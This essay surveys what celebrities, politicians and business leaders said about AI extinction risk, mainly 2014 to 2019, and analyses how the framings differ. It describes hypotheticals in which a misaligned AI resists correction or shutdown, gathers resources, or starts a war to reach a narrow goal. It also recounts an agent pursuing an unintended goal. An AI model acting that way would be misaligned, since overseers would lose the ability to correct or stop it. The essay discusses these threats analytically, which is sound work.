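# What celebrities, politicians and business leaders said about AI extinction risk, 2016 to 2026

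## The claim that AI could end humanity, and who first made it famous

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people need intelligence to do, such as use language, plan or write software. People who say AI could end humanity fear that engineers may one day build a system more capable than any person, fail to give it the right goals, and find that nobody can stop it. This worry is older than AI itself. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that the computing pioneer Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* when he wrote about machines taking control. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener had similar concerns. For decades the idea reached few people outside research and science fiction.

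That changed in 2014 and early 2015, when the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates each told a mass audience that they were worried. Over the next decade, entertainers, politicians, investors, religious leaders and a king variously repeated the claim, changed it or called it false.

### The argument

If a company built a system that could plan, persuade and write software better than any human, and its goals differed from ours, people who tried to correct it or switch it off would be in the way of those goals. The system would also be better at stopping them than they would be at correcting it. It would not need to hate anyone or be conscious to resist them.

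The goals might differ because developers train a modern system on examples and feedback rather than writing its goals down, and it may learn something other than what they meant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, gives a small example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Researchers call a system "misaligned" when its behavior conflicts with what people intended.

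In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for why an AI with the wrong goal could be dangerous. He argued that almost any final goal gives a capable system reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and resist changes to its aims, since all of these help it achieve the goal. Oxford researchers used the same reasoning in an early list of threats to civilisation, which the security company Sophos described in February 2015. They argued that a very intelligent system would seek "maximal resources for almost all initial AI motivations", and that if those motivations left out human survival, it would build a world without humans. They therefore considered AI the only risk on their list more likely to cause extinction than a milder disaster.

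The *International AI Safety Report 2026* breaks the scenario into three conditions that would all have to hold: AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must be disposed to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Each condition is open to dispute. Some experts find extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

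Another objection is that extinction risk gets too much attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who questioned how seriously anyone should take such worries, and Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister then working for Meta, who wanted the focus on problems that AI already causes. This objection does not refute the argument itself, since a danger can be real and still get too much attention. The same paper found hardly any scholarly work that set out the sceptical case systematically, so that case has mostly appeared in interviews and blog posts.

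### Four terms that speakers mix up

*Extinction risk* is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. *Existential risk* is broader and also includes events that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Politicians sometimes use "existential" more loosely, for any very serious threat.

*Superintelligence* means AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A program that beats everyone at chess and can do nothing else does not qualify.

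*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, whether or not anyone dies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Even if people can never regain control, extinction need not follow. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* also counts futures in which humanity survives but permanently ceases to matter. Warning that we may lose control of AI is therefore different from predicting that it will kill us, though headline writers often equate the two.

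### Four ways to frame the danger

Statements about AI also differ in their framing, meaning which harm they put first. On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published an article by Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek that contains three of the four main framings. Russell is a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook; the other three are physicists. The occasion for the article was *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a scientist who becomes a machine, and the four warned readers not to dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction.

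Hawking and his co-authors began with extinction, writing that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in human history and that "it might also be the last". They then noted that armed forces were considering weapons that choose and kill their own targets. They also raised the risk of losing control, writing that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

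The fourth framing, human meaning and dignity, is absent from the article. Russ White, an internet infrastructure architect, expressed this kind of concern to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, an American research group. He doubted that even much more advanced AI would pose the physical threat people imagine. According to the center's summary, he worried about the loss of thinking skills and social cohesion and "the destruction of dignity". A person can therefore reject the extinction claim and still consider AI a grave danger.

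How people frame a danger affects what they ask for. On weapons, Hawking and his co-authors could point to a treaty ban that the United Nations and Human Rights Watch already advocated, but they had no such policy for the long-term danger and called for more research.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, began his warnings on Twitter in early August 2014, when he recommended Bostrom's book and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second message, he said he hoped humans are not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces both messages.

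On 24 October 2014, an audience member asked Musk about AI at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) conference on aeronautics and astronautics. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he replied with the phrase that people remembered: "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He compared AI's developers to the man in horror stories who is sure his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. Musk added that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with the AI he had in mind.

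News reports stated Musk's views more firmly than he had. Headlines reported that he had declared AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", but he had introduced that phrase with "If I were to guess" and finished with "it's probably that". On policy, he said only that he was leaning towards "some regulatory oversight", perhaps by both national and international bodies. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) described this as a call for an international regulatory framework.

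Hawking gave his best-known warning on 2 December 2014, again in reply to a question about something else. The BBC was interviewing him about his new speech system, which Intel had built with help from the keyboard company SwiftKey and which used a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. Hawking, who had lost his natural voice to motor neurone disease, said such primitive AI had proved very useful. He then added a sentence that newspapers around the world printed: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, took a milder view in the same BBC report, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He expected humans to stay in charge for "a decently long time", but conceded that a machine more intelligent than us might help us, sideline us or conceivably destroy us.

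In January 2015 both men signed an open letter calling for research into making AI beneficial and safe. Musk also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, to fund such research. An organiser writes an open letter for many people to sign, so a signatory's own views may differ from the text.

On 28 January 2015, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user asked Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he wrote. He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well, and that a few decades later their intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern". He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. According to The Week, Eric Horvitz of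 Microsoft Research had said days earlier that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risk. Yet Horvitz had also helped to set up a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University that included loss of control among its topics.

Gates gave this answer in 2015, though some web pages date it to 2019. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reported it the same day, and Sophos quoted it three weeks later. Gates held another Reddit session in March 2016, and the two are easy to confuse because *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) covered the later one under a headline about his agreement with Musk and Hawking.

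Writers often name Bostrom's book as the common source of these warnings. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), for instance, presents Musk's and Gates's remarks as following the "highly influential" *Superintelligence*. The link is clear for Musk, who told his followers to read it, although The Christian Science Monitor noted that he also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*. Gates said he would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book in a joint interview with Musk, reported in CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015). The interview took place about two months after the Reddit session, so it suggests but doesn't prove that the book influenced what Gates said there.

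Hawking's article in *The Independent* came out two months before Bostrom's book. It credited Good, who in 1965 had described machines that repeatedly improve their own design. But it also listed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute among the few places doing serious research on the problem.

### Who counts as a non-specialist

A non-specialist here is a prominent person whose standing comes from outside AI research. Hawking fits because the public knew him for his work on black holes, though he was a scientist and had written about AI with a leading computer scientist. Gates fits as a business leader with a long career in software.

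Musk is the hardest person to classify. He co-founded the AI laboratory OpenAI in December 2015 and founded another, xAI, in 2023. Heads of AI laboratories are specialists, and this history includes them only where their warnings prompted others to speak or where they signed statements alongside them. But Musk was famous for cars and rockets before he ran a laboratory, and his early warnings made him a model for later speakers, so it makes most sense to treat him as a business leader with a stake in AI.

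In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Vassilis Galanos, who studies technology and society, called such people "expanding experts", prestigious figures whose knowledge of their own fields is beyond doubt but whose knowledge of AI is questionable. Galanos traced their statements from 2014 to 2018 into government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found AI experts largely missing from the debate. Russell's part in the 1 May article is an exception, but most of the coverage named Hawking, Musk and Gates.

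Their fame matters because few people can judge the technical argument for themselves. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites several studies showing that the non-technical public poorly understands how AI works and relies on shortcuts, including cues from elites. A warning from Hawking could therefore influence people whether or not he was right.

### How to compare one statement with another

In its headline on the Reddit session, Quartz wrote that Gates "joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary". The three men had said different things. Statements like theirs, whether from 2014 or 2026, can be compared on five points: who is speaking and with what interest, what harm they name, what they think would cause it, when they expect it, and what they demand. Speakers may demand nothing, or they may call for research, regulation, a *pause* or a *prohibition*.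 A pause is a temporary halt to training AI systems above some level of capability. A prohibition is a ban on building superintelligence that stays in force until stated conditions are met.

Hawking, who made the statement to the BBC, was a physicist with no evident money in AI, but he did have a connection to declare. He, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, as the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) mentioned when it announced their article. The article named the centre as one of the few bodies doing serious work on the problem, but its biographical notes left out the board seats.

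Hawking described the harm as extinction, "the end of the human race", but he went on to say that humans "would be superseded", which could mean that machines kill us or only that they displace us. He was giving an opinion about a possibility, since he said "could" and the fuller wording in AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) begins with "But I think".

To explain how AI could end humanity, Hawking told the BBC that full AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back. This explains why machines might overtake us, but it leaves out their goals and so doesn't explain why they would then harm us. Much of Bostrom's book is about that step.

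Hawking gave no date in the interview and made no demands. He had asked for more research seven months earlier, but he didn't mention that in the interview.

| | Musk at MIT, October 2014 | Hawking to the BBC, December 2014 | Gates on Reddit, January 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and interest | Business leader; investor in the AI company Vicarious | Physicist; adviser to a centre that studies existential risk | Co-founder of Microsoft, which was developing AI |
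| Harm | Probably the "biggest existential threat" | The end of the human race | A "concern", in reply to a question about existential threat |
| Cause | Makers who wrongly believe that they can control AI | AI that redesigns itself faster than humans can evolve | Machine intelligence that grows "strong enough" |
| Date | None | None | A few decades after machines take over many jobs |
| Demand | Some regulatory oversight | None | None |

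Interest is the hardest of the five points to judge. Musk had invested in Vicarious, alongside the actor Ashton Kutcher and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, in a $40 million funding round, and said he wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on". That may have been his real reason, or he may have been talking up the power of a technology he partly owned. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) records a similar suspicion about his gift to the Future of Life Institute, that he meant it to head off public hostility before it could hurt AI's profits. Musk's motives have no bearing on whether his warning was true.

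## 2016 to 2022: a few famous people warn of a distant danger

Hawking and Musk kept warning about AI after 2015, and for several years few other famous people were as persistent. They now spoke to audiences with money or power, including US state governors, and said more about what those audiences should do. Most other public figures who discussed the subject were either repeating these warnings or responding to them.

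### Hawking in Cambridge and Lisbon

On 19 October 2016 Hawking opened the £10 million Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which brought together Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The University of Cambridge published a transcript of his speech in *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. He saw "no deep difference" between what a biological brain and a computer can achieve, so he concluded that computers could in theory match human intelligence and then exceed it. He said creating AI might be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, and possibly "the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

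Hawking spoke of autonomous weapons, economic disruption and new ways for "the few to oppress the many", risks that had nothing to do with machines escaping control. He then added that AI "could develop a will of its own" that conflicts with ours. That would give AI a reason to harm people, which he hadn't included in his 2014 warning to the BBC. He didn't say where the will would come from.

The American author and podcaster Sam Harris gave a more concise version of this warning the same month, in a remark that the campaign group ControlAI lists. He feared that people would build machines so much more competent than themselves that "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own could destroy us", whether or not the machines were conscious.

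Hawking wanted more research, as he had in 2014. "I am very glad that someone was listening to me!" he told the new centre's staff and guests.

On 6 November 2017, he spoke by broadcast to a far larger audience at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. Feedzai, a company that sells AI for detecting fraud, had invited him, according to The National's *AI could be 'worst event in the history of our civilisation'*. He repeated much of his Cambridge speech but put more emphasis on uncertainty. He said "We just don't know" whether AI will help us without limit, ignore us or "conceivably" destroy us.

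Hawking's requests in Lisbon were broader and vaguer. Lucy Ingham reported in *Stephen Hawking* that he asked for "best practice and effective management" in all areas of AI's development, and for research that joined computer science to law and economics. He urged the companies in the hall to work on AI's benefit to society as well as its capability. He also described a draft report in which members of the European Parliament called for rules on robots and a European agency to advise on them. He spoke as if they had yet to vote, but the Parliament had adopted its resolution that February, as Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister and member of the Parliament, noted in *Why Europe should lead the way on AI and robotics* (2017).

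In both speeches, Hawking called destruction one possibility among several. "I am an optimist," he said in Lisbon, and Ingham complained that headlines had portrayed Hawking as a prophet of doom. After his death in March 2018, accounts of his warning became stronger. An AFP report carried by the Bangladeshi agency BSS (2019) said he had warned that AI "will eventually turn on and 'annihilate' humanity".

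### Musk asks for a regulator

On 15 July 2017 Musk appeared before the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. Nevada's governor, Brian Sandoval, asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs, but Musk spoke mainly about a different risk. "AI is a fundamental existential risk for human civilization," he said, according to the e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He argued that car accidents, plane crashes and faulty drugs had harmed some people but had never threatened society as a whole.

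Musk argued that governments should regulate AI before it causes harm. He said they normally wait until many bad things have happened and the public protests, then spend years setting up an agency while companies resist. Societies survived that delay with cars and aircraft, but Musk said that with a risk to civilisation it is too late "by the time we are reactive".

He also explained why companies would not slow down by themselves. A company that held back while a competitor built AI would lose to it, and its shareholders would ask why it wasn't moving faster. Only a regulator could tell all the companies at once to "really pause and make sure this is safe". He meant that companies would have to pass a check before proceeding, much as the Federal Aviation Administration checks aircraft makers.

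Musk said much less about how AI would destroy civilisation. His clearest example was an investment fund that tells its AI only to maximise the value of its portfolio. The AI bets against consumer stocks, buys defence stocks and starts a war. In *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (2017), Jonathan Vanian quoted the example from a Werner Herzog documentary and noted that Musk told the governors a similar story. The fund wants only profit, and the war follows because its instruction leaves out everything else that people care about. This is a simple version of Bostrom's argument, though Vanian took it as a story about unethical use.

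Some governors doubted that they should regulate a technology still in development, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, a republished report by the American broadcaster NPR. Musk replied that government should first gain "insight" into the state of research, and that people would then be "extremely afraid", as they should be. John Hickenlooper of Colorado said of the reaction in the room, "You could have heard a pin drop." NPR also reported that Musk had called AI "the scariest problem". He may well have meant jobs, because in the transcript he had just predicted that robots would do everything better than people and admitted that he didn't know what to do about it.

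Less than three weeks later, Musk softened his request. Kirsten Korosec's *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (2017) quotes him as saying on a Tesla earnings call that "insight is different from oversight". He said government should first understand what was happening and then decide what rules public safety required. He denied wanting to stop AI development and blamed "straw man, hyperbole things" in the press.

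On 11 March 2018, Elon Musk told the South by Southwest (SXSW) festival in Austin, Texas, that "AI is far more dangerous than nukes". In 2014 he had written only that it was "potentially" more dangerous. By 2018 he wanted both insight into AI and oversight of it. The International Business Times reported that he asked why no public body supervised AI when nobody would let people build nuclear warheads as they pleased. He also made a distinction that many accounts of his views leave out, which Jay Syrmopoulos quoted in *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*. Musk said narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, would eliminate jobs and produce better weapons but was "not a species-level risk", whereas digital superintelligence was.

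Musk said that experts who doubted AI was progressing should look at Go, a board game in which a program by Google's laboratory DeepMind had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. "Their batting average is quite weak," he said. Stephen Smith had already warned that successes in narrow problems like Go gave a "false perception" of general, human-level intelligence. He was writing to the White House in 2016 on behalf of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI researchers. Musk had a good case that experts had been too pessimistic about the speed of progress, but a win at a game with fixed rules was much weaker evidence that machines would soon outthink people at everything.

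### Clinton's conversations in Silicon Valley

In *What Happened* (2017), her book about losing the 2016 presidential election, Hillary Clinton wrote that Musk, Gates, Hawking and Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had warned that AI could become "an existential security threat". She quoted Musk's line that AI is "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and asked readers whether they knew of any film "where the machines start thinking for themselves that ends well".

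Clinton wrote that each campaign trip to Silicon Valley had left her more alarmed. Her staff "lived in fear" that she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall meeting in Iowa. "Maybe I should have," she added. Her aides thought the subject would make her look odd to voters, and she left it until after the election.

Clinton's more detailed worries were about work. She cited a forecast that automation could put a third of American men aged 25 to 54 out of work by 2050, Allee Manning reported in *Hillary Clinton Says She Should Have Addressed 'Rise of the Robots'*. In November 2017 Clinton told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that as president she would have set up a "blue ribbon commission", a panel of eminent people from many fields, to decide America's policy on AI. She said Gates, Musk and Hawking, who feared superintelligence, were "sounding an alarm that we're not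 hearing", but her own concerns were largely about nearer problems. The matters she listed for the panel included driverless vehicles and the manipulation of personal data, Mike Brown reported in *Hillary Clinton Reveals How She Would Have Tackled the A.I. Era*.

### Obama puts hackers ahead of robots

Barack Obama had heard the same warnings but drew a different conclusion. Jack Crosbie's *Obama Reassures USA* describes an interview with him that WIRED published on 12 October 2016, a week before Hawking spoke in Cambridge. Obama said generalised AI is what people hear about in science fiction, where computers decide that we are "not all that useful" and drug us or put us in the Matrix. His science advisers had given him the impression that it was "a reasonably long way away". He said specialised AI, which applies algorithms to particular complex tasks, was already part of daily life.

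Obama was worried about specialised AI. In a passage that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute reproduced, he reasoned that if a program could master Go, one that maximised profits on the stock exchange was "probably within sight", and its owner might crash the market. Someone might also order an algorithm to penetrate the nuclear codes and launch missiles. He told his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about hostile states and groups breaking into computer systems, which he saw as an extension of existing cybersecurity work.

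Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab, who took part in the interview, said a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years. He thought it would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could watch for. Obama laughed and said somebody should stay "close to the power cord".

The joke ignores Bostrom's point that a capable system would try to stop people from unplugging it. Obama's considered view was more careful, and he saw "some prudence" in working out benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching, so that "our kids, or our grandkids" could see it coming and deal with it. The remark appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a digest by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the danger from superintelligence.

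Obama's science office published a report on AI the same month and ranked the dangers in the same order. Its officials described a future in which people had lost control of their destiny at best and were "extinct at worst". They noted that science fiction had long explored the scenario and "influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to it, but concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

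The officials argued that in the near to medium term the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems, and pay for research on the longer term. This is a good argument as long as superintelligence is far away and governments would notice its approach. The officials thought general AI was at least decades off. They also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave it at least an even chance of arriving by 2040, then 24 years away.

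The office had asked for public comments before writing the report, and several organisations used theirs to complain about famous non-experts. Smith wrote for the AAAI that most AI researchers were sceptical of the superintelligence that "prominent individuals from non-AI disciplines" kept discussing. Sven Koenig, writing for another professional body, objected that the media featured "the opinions of celebrity non-experts". He worried that people who overrate AI might use it carelessly, and that their disappointment might later turn them against research.

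Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. His argument counts against Hawking's talk of a machine with a will of its own, but not against Harris's version of the fear or Musk's story of the investment fund, because neither requires a machine to feel or want anything in the human sense.

### Zuckerberg, Pinker and Ma reject the warning

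Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought the warnings did harm. On 23 July 2017, eight days after Musk met the governors, a viewer brought up Musk's fears during Zuckerberg's live question-and-answer broadcast. According to the World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* (2017), Zuckerberg replied that he did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that in some ways he found this "pretty irresponsible".

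Zuckerberg agreed that people need to be careful about what they build and how others will use it, but he opposed slowing down. He said AI would prevent car accidents and was already helping doctors diagnose illness, so anyone "arguing against AI" was arguing against safer cars and better medicine. Musk answered on Twitter two days later: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." That evening Zuckerberg published a post about the promise of AI that mentioned an award for a Facebook research paper. Vanian read the post as a reply to Musk.

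Zuckerberg was defending the AI used in cars and clinics, while Musk, who sold cars that depended on such AI, feared superintelligence. Neither man discussed whether governments could restrain work on superintelligence without also delaying safer cars. If they could not, Zuckerberg's objection would hold. Both men had money at stake, since Tesla and Facebook relied on progress in machine learning. Pedro Domingos, a researcher at the University of Washington, sided against Musk. "Many of us have tried to educate him," Domingos told WIRED, about "real vs. imaginary dangers of AI".

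Musk had a similar quarrel in February 2018 with Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, who had said that someone truly afraid of AI would stop building self-driving cars. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker* (David Z. Morris, 2018) quotes Musk's reply that humanity is "in deep trouble" if even Pinker could not tell the narrow AI in a car from general AI. This was fairer than his answer to Zuckerberg, because it named the distinction central to the dispute.

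Jack Ma, the co-founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, went further than either critic when he debated Musk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 29 August 2019. He called the danger impossible, where Zuckerberg had only called the warnings irresponsible. "Human beings can never create another thing that is smarter than human beings," Ma said, according to Caixin's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019).

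Ma, who admitted that he was "not a tech guy", supported this by distinguishing cleverness from smartness. He said that cleverness comes from knowledge, and that computers may have more of it than we do, but that smartness comes from experience, and wisdom from the heart, which a computer lacks. According to BSS, he also said that humans had invented the computer and that he had "never seen a computer invent a human being." But DeepMind's engineers had already built a program that played Go far better than they could, and it had learned partly from its own experience of playing. Ma gave no reason why the same could not happen with other abilities, so he did not show that it was impossible.

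Musk told Ma that his confidence sounded "like famous last words". He predicted that computers would grow impatient with slow humans and find talking to them "like talking to a tree". He suggested that people could keep up by connecting their brains to computers, and promoted Neuralink, his company developing implants to do this. Musk did not ask governments for anything this time, but Ma wanted them to spend the next ten or twenty years reforming education, to prepare children for a future in which people might work three days a week for four hours a day.

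The setting may have made the encounter milder. Tesla was close to finishing its first overseas factory, in Shanghai, and China was its second largest market, according to the South China Morning Post's *AI face-off*. Alibaba depended on AI too. The two men had no commercial reason to ask the Chinese government for strict rules, and they did not ask for any.

### Weapons and world power

AI weapons were a much closer danger, and there was already an international forum that could act on warnings about them. On 21 August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies published an open letter to the member states of the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, organised the letter. Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, both signed it.

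The founders warned that weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves would be a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Such weapons would let people fight wars on a larger scale and faster than humans can follow. Despots and terrorists could turn them on civilians, and hackers could take them over. The signatories had unusual standing because their own companies were developing technology that others could turn into these weapons.

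Press reports often described the letter as a call for a ban. Scroll.in's *Artificial intelligence could be the cause for World War III* (2017) described the signatories as "seeking a ban on killer robots". The text was less specific. In it, the signatories welcomed the group of government experts that the member states had set up to discuss the weapons, regretted that the group's first meeting had been cancelled over unpaid dues, and implored governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". Many signatories did want a ban, and Musk had signed a 2015 letter calling for one on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control.

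Eleven days later the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, gave a televised lesson to schoolchildren at the start of the school year. He told them that AI was the future of all mankind and brought threats that were hard to predict. He said that whichever country led in the field "will become the ruler of the world", GantNews reported. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side whose drones had lost would have to surrender, according to SBS's *Putin* (2017).

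Headlines focused on Putin's remark about ruling the world, as in David Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). In the same lesson, Putin said that nobody should gain a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its knowledge, as it did with nuclear technology. It is hard to know how sincere he was. Either way, his remark about ruling the world described AI as a prize, and a government that believes a rival may win it has a reason to hurry.

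On 4 September, Musk shared an article about Putin's remarks and wrote, "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo," The Moscow Times reported. He ranked North Korea, which was testing nuclear weapons at the time, low among threats to civilisation, according to *Elon Musk predicts World War III*.

He then added that the war might begin without any leader's decision, if an AI judged a pre-emptive strike the most likely path to victory. The first message describes an ordinary arms race in which people remain responsible, but the addition describes a loss of human control. His warning about countries also extended the argument he had made to the governors, that companies could not risk slowing down alone. He had proposed a regulator to the governors as the remedy, but no regulator has authority over China, Russia and the United States, and he proposed no alternative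 in these messages.

In the WIRED interview, Obama said that work on international norms and ways of verifying them, for cybersecurity in general and AI in particular, was still "in its infancy". He said the United States should offer to restrain itself if others would do the same. He expected this to be difficult because attack and defence look so alike in this field.

### Kissinger on judgement without reasons

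Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, feared that AI would end the Enlightenment's way of thinking. *The Atlantic* published his essay "How the Enlightenment Ends" in its June 2018 issue, when he was 95. He admitted he had no technical competence. A few years earlier he had almost skipped a conference session on AI, but stayed when the speaker described a program that had taught itself Go by practising and would soon challenge the world's best players.

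Kissinger's argument begins with the printing press, which spread knowledge that readers could examine for themselves. Over time, reason replaced religious doctrine as the way educated Europeans explained the world. Modern politics and science grew out of the belief that people can understand their circumstances and give reasons for what they do. Kissinger thought the internet was already weakening the habit of reasoning, because users retrieve facts without asking what they mean, and leaders who must react to a stream of opinion have no time to reflect.

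He argued that AI would take the process further because older machines only carried out purposes that people had set, while AI could set objectives of its own. This is the weakest step in his argument, since DeepMind's engineers gave their program the objective of winning at Go, and the program worked out how. But the rest of the argument requires only that a machine can reach a goal in a way its makers did not plan.

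Kissinger thought such a machine might misinterpret what people want, since it lacks the context that humans take for granted. He considered this more likely than machines turning on their creators, as in science fiction. He also thought a machine might change human values even while doing what people asked. People have played Go partly to learn about themselves and how to think, but a Go program plays only to win, and players who copy it may lose sight of those other reasons to play.

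Kissinger's essay takes its title from an argument about explanation. If an AI regularly made better decisions than we do but could not explain them in terms we understand, we would have good reason to follow them but no way to judge them. The more decisions we handed over, the more we would live by conclusions that nobody could justify. People had made sense of the world through religion, then reason, then history and ideology, and Kissinger asked what would become of human consciousness once machines surpassed its ability to explain the world.

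Kissinger was imagining a world in which people depend on judgements that no human being can check. People already depend on judgements they cannot check themselves, but someone else can. Few patients can assess a surgeon's reasoning, for example, but another surgeon can question it. Scientists could likewise investigate aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Kissinger's argument is also harder to dismiss as fantasy than Hawking's or Musk's, because it does not depend on superintelligence or a hostile machine, and by 2018 programs were already making decisions that their makers could not fully explain.

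Others who feared for human meaning worried that people would no longer be useful. Verhofstadt cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose book *Homo Deus* raised the prospect that better algorithms and genetic engineering would make most people superfluous. This worry is separate from Kissinger's, because a person could lose either a job or the understanding he valued without losing the other.

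Kissinger asked the American government to consider a presidential commission of eminent thinkers who would develop a national vision for AI. Clinton had made a similar proposal seven months earlier, though she started from jobs and data rather than from philosophy, as he did. Kissinger returned to the subject in *The Age of AI* (2021), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher.

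### Science fiction and policy

Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, joked about AI wiping out humanity in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2019. He wondered whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for the old or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". He also joked that synthetic biology might bring "terrifying limbless chickens" to the table. His serious concern was governments that use technology for surveillance and censorship, and he invited the delegates to a summit in London to work on shared principles.

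Plenty of other evidence shows that people heard these warnings as science fiction. Stephanie Mlot opened *White House* (2016), her report on Obama's AI plans, with what movies teach about government-created AI. In *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All* (2017), Hallie Detrick teased Hawking for his "confidence-inspiring words". Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, told Obama's officials that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs".

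The speakers encouraged comparisons with science fiction. Clinton used films to make her argument, and Musk had compared AI to HAL 9000. When he attacked Zuckerberg, he promised a "movie on the subject coming soon". A photograph with Rob Preliasco's *Our Last Innovation* (2018) shows Musk on stage at SXSW with Jonathan Nolan, the co-creator of *Westworld*, a television series about androids who rebel.

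People can recognise a film plot in a warning and still take the danger seriously. The European Parliament opened its resolution of February 2017 with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, and also acknowledged that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. Verhofstadt began his article with Frankenstein too. He called the fear that our creations will turn on us a "paranoid fantasy" and then argued for rules, an agency and legal liability for robots. Politicians used fiction to introduce the subject, so its link with fiction does not explain why they did so little about extinction.

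The danger's distance better explains why politicians did little. Obama, his science office and most researchers expected general AI to be decades away, if it ever came. Even Preliasco, who wrote sympathetically about Musk's fears, put superintelligence within the lifetime of "children born today". Few politicians spend money or risk votes on a danger that far off. The speakers' demands were also easy to meet or ignore. Hawking asked for research, and new centres were already doing some. Musk called at different times for oversight, insight or both, but never published a draft law, and Clinton was out of office.

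Governments in these years followed the other framings. President Donald Trump's administration at first gave the subject little attention. In March 2017 the treasury secretary, Steve Mnuchin, said that AI taking jobs was "not even on our radar screen" and might be 50 to 100 years away. In 2018 Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Schmidt as its chair. It was a panel of eminent people, as Clinton and Kissinger had each wanted, but Congress told it to study defence and competition with rivals. Its final report, in 2021, was much more relevant to Putin's remark than to Musk's. It urged the United States to win the technological contest with China and advised against joining a global ban on autonomous weapons.

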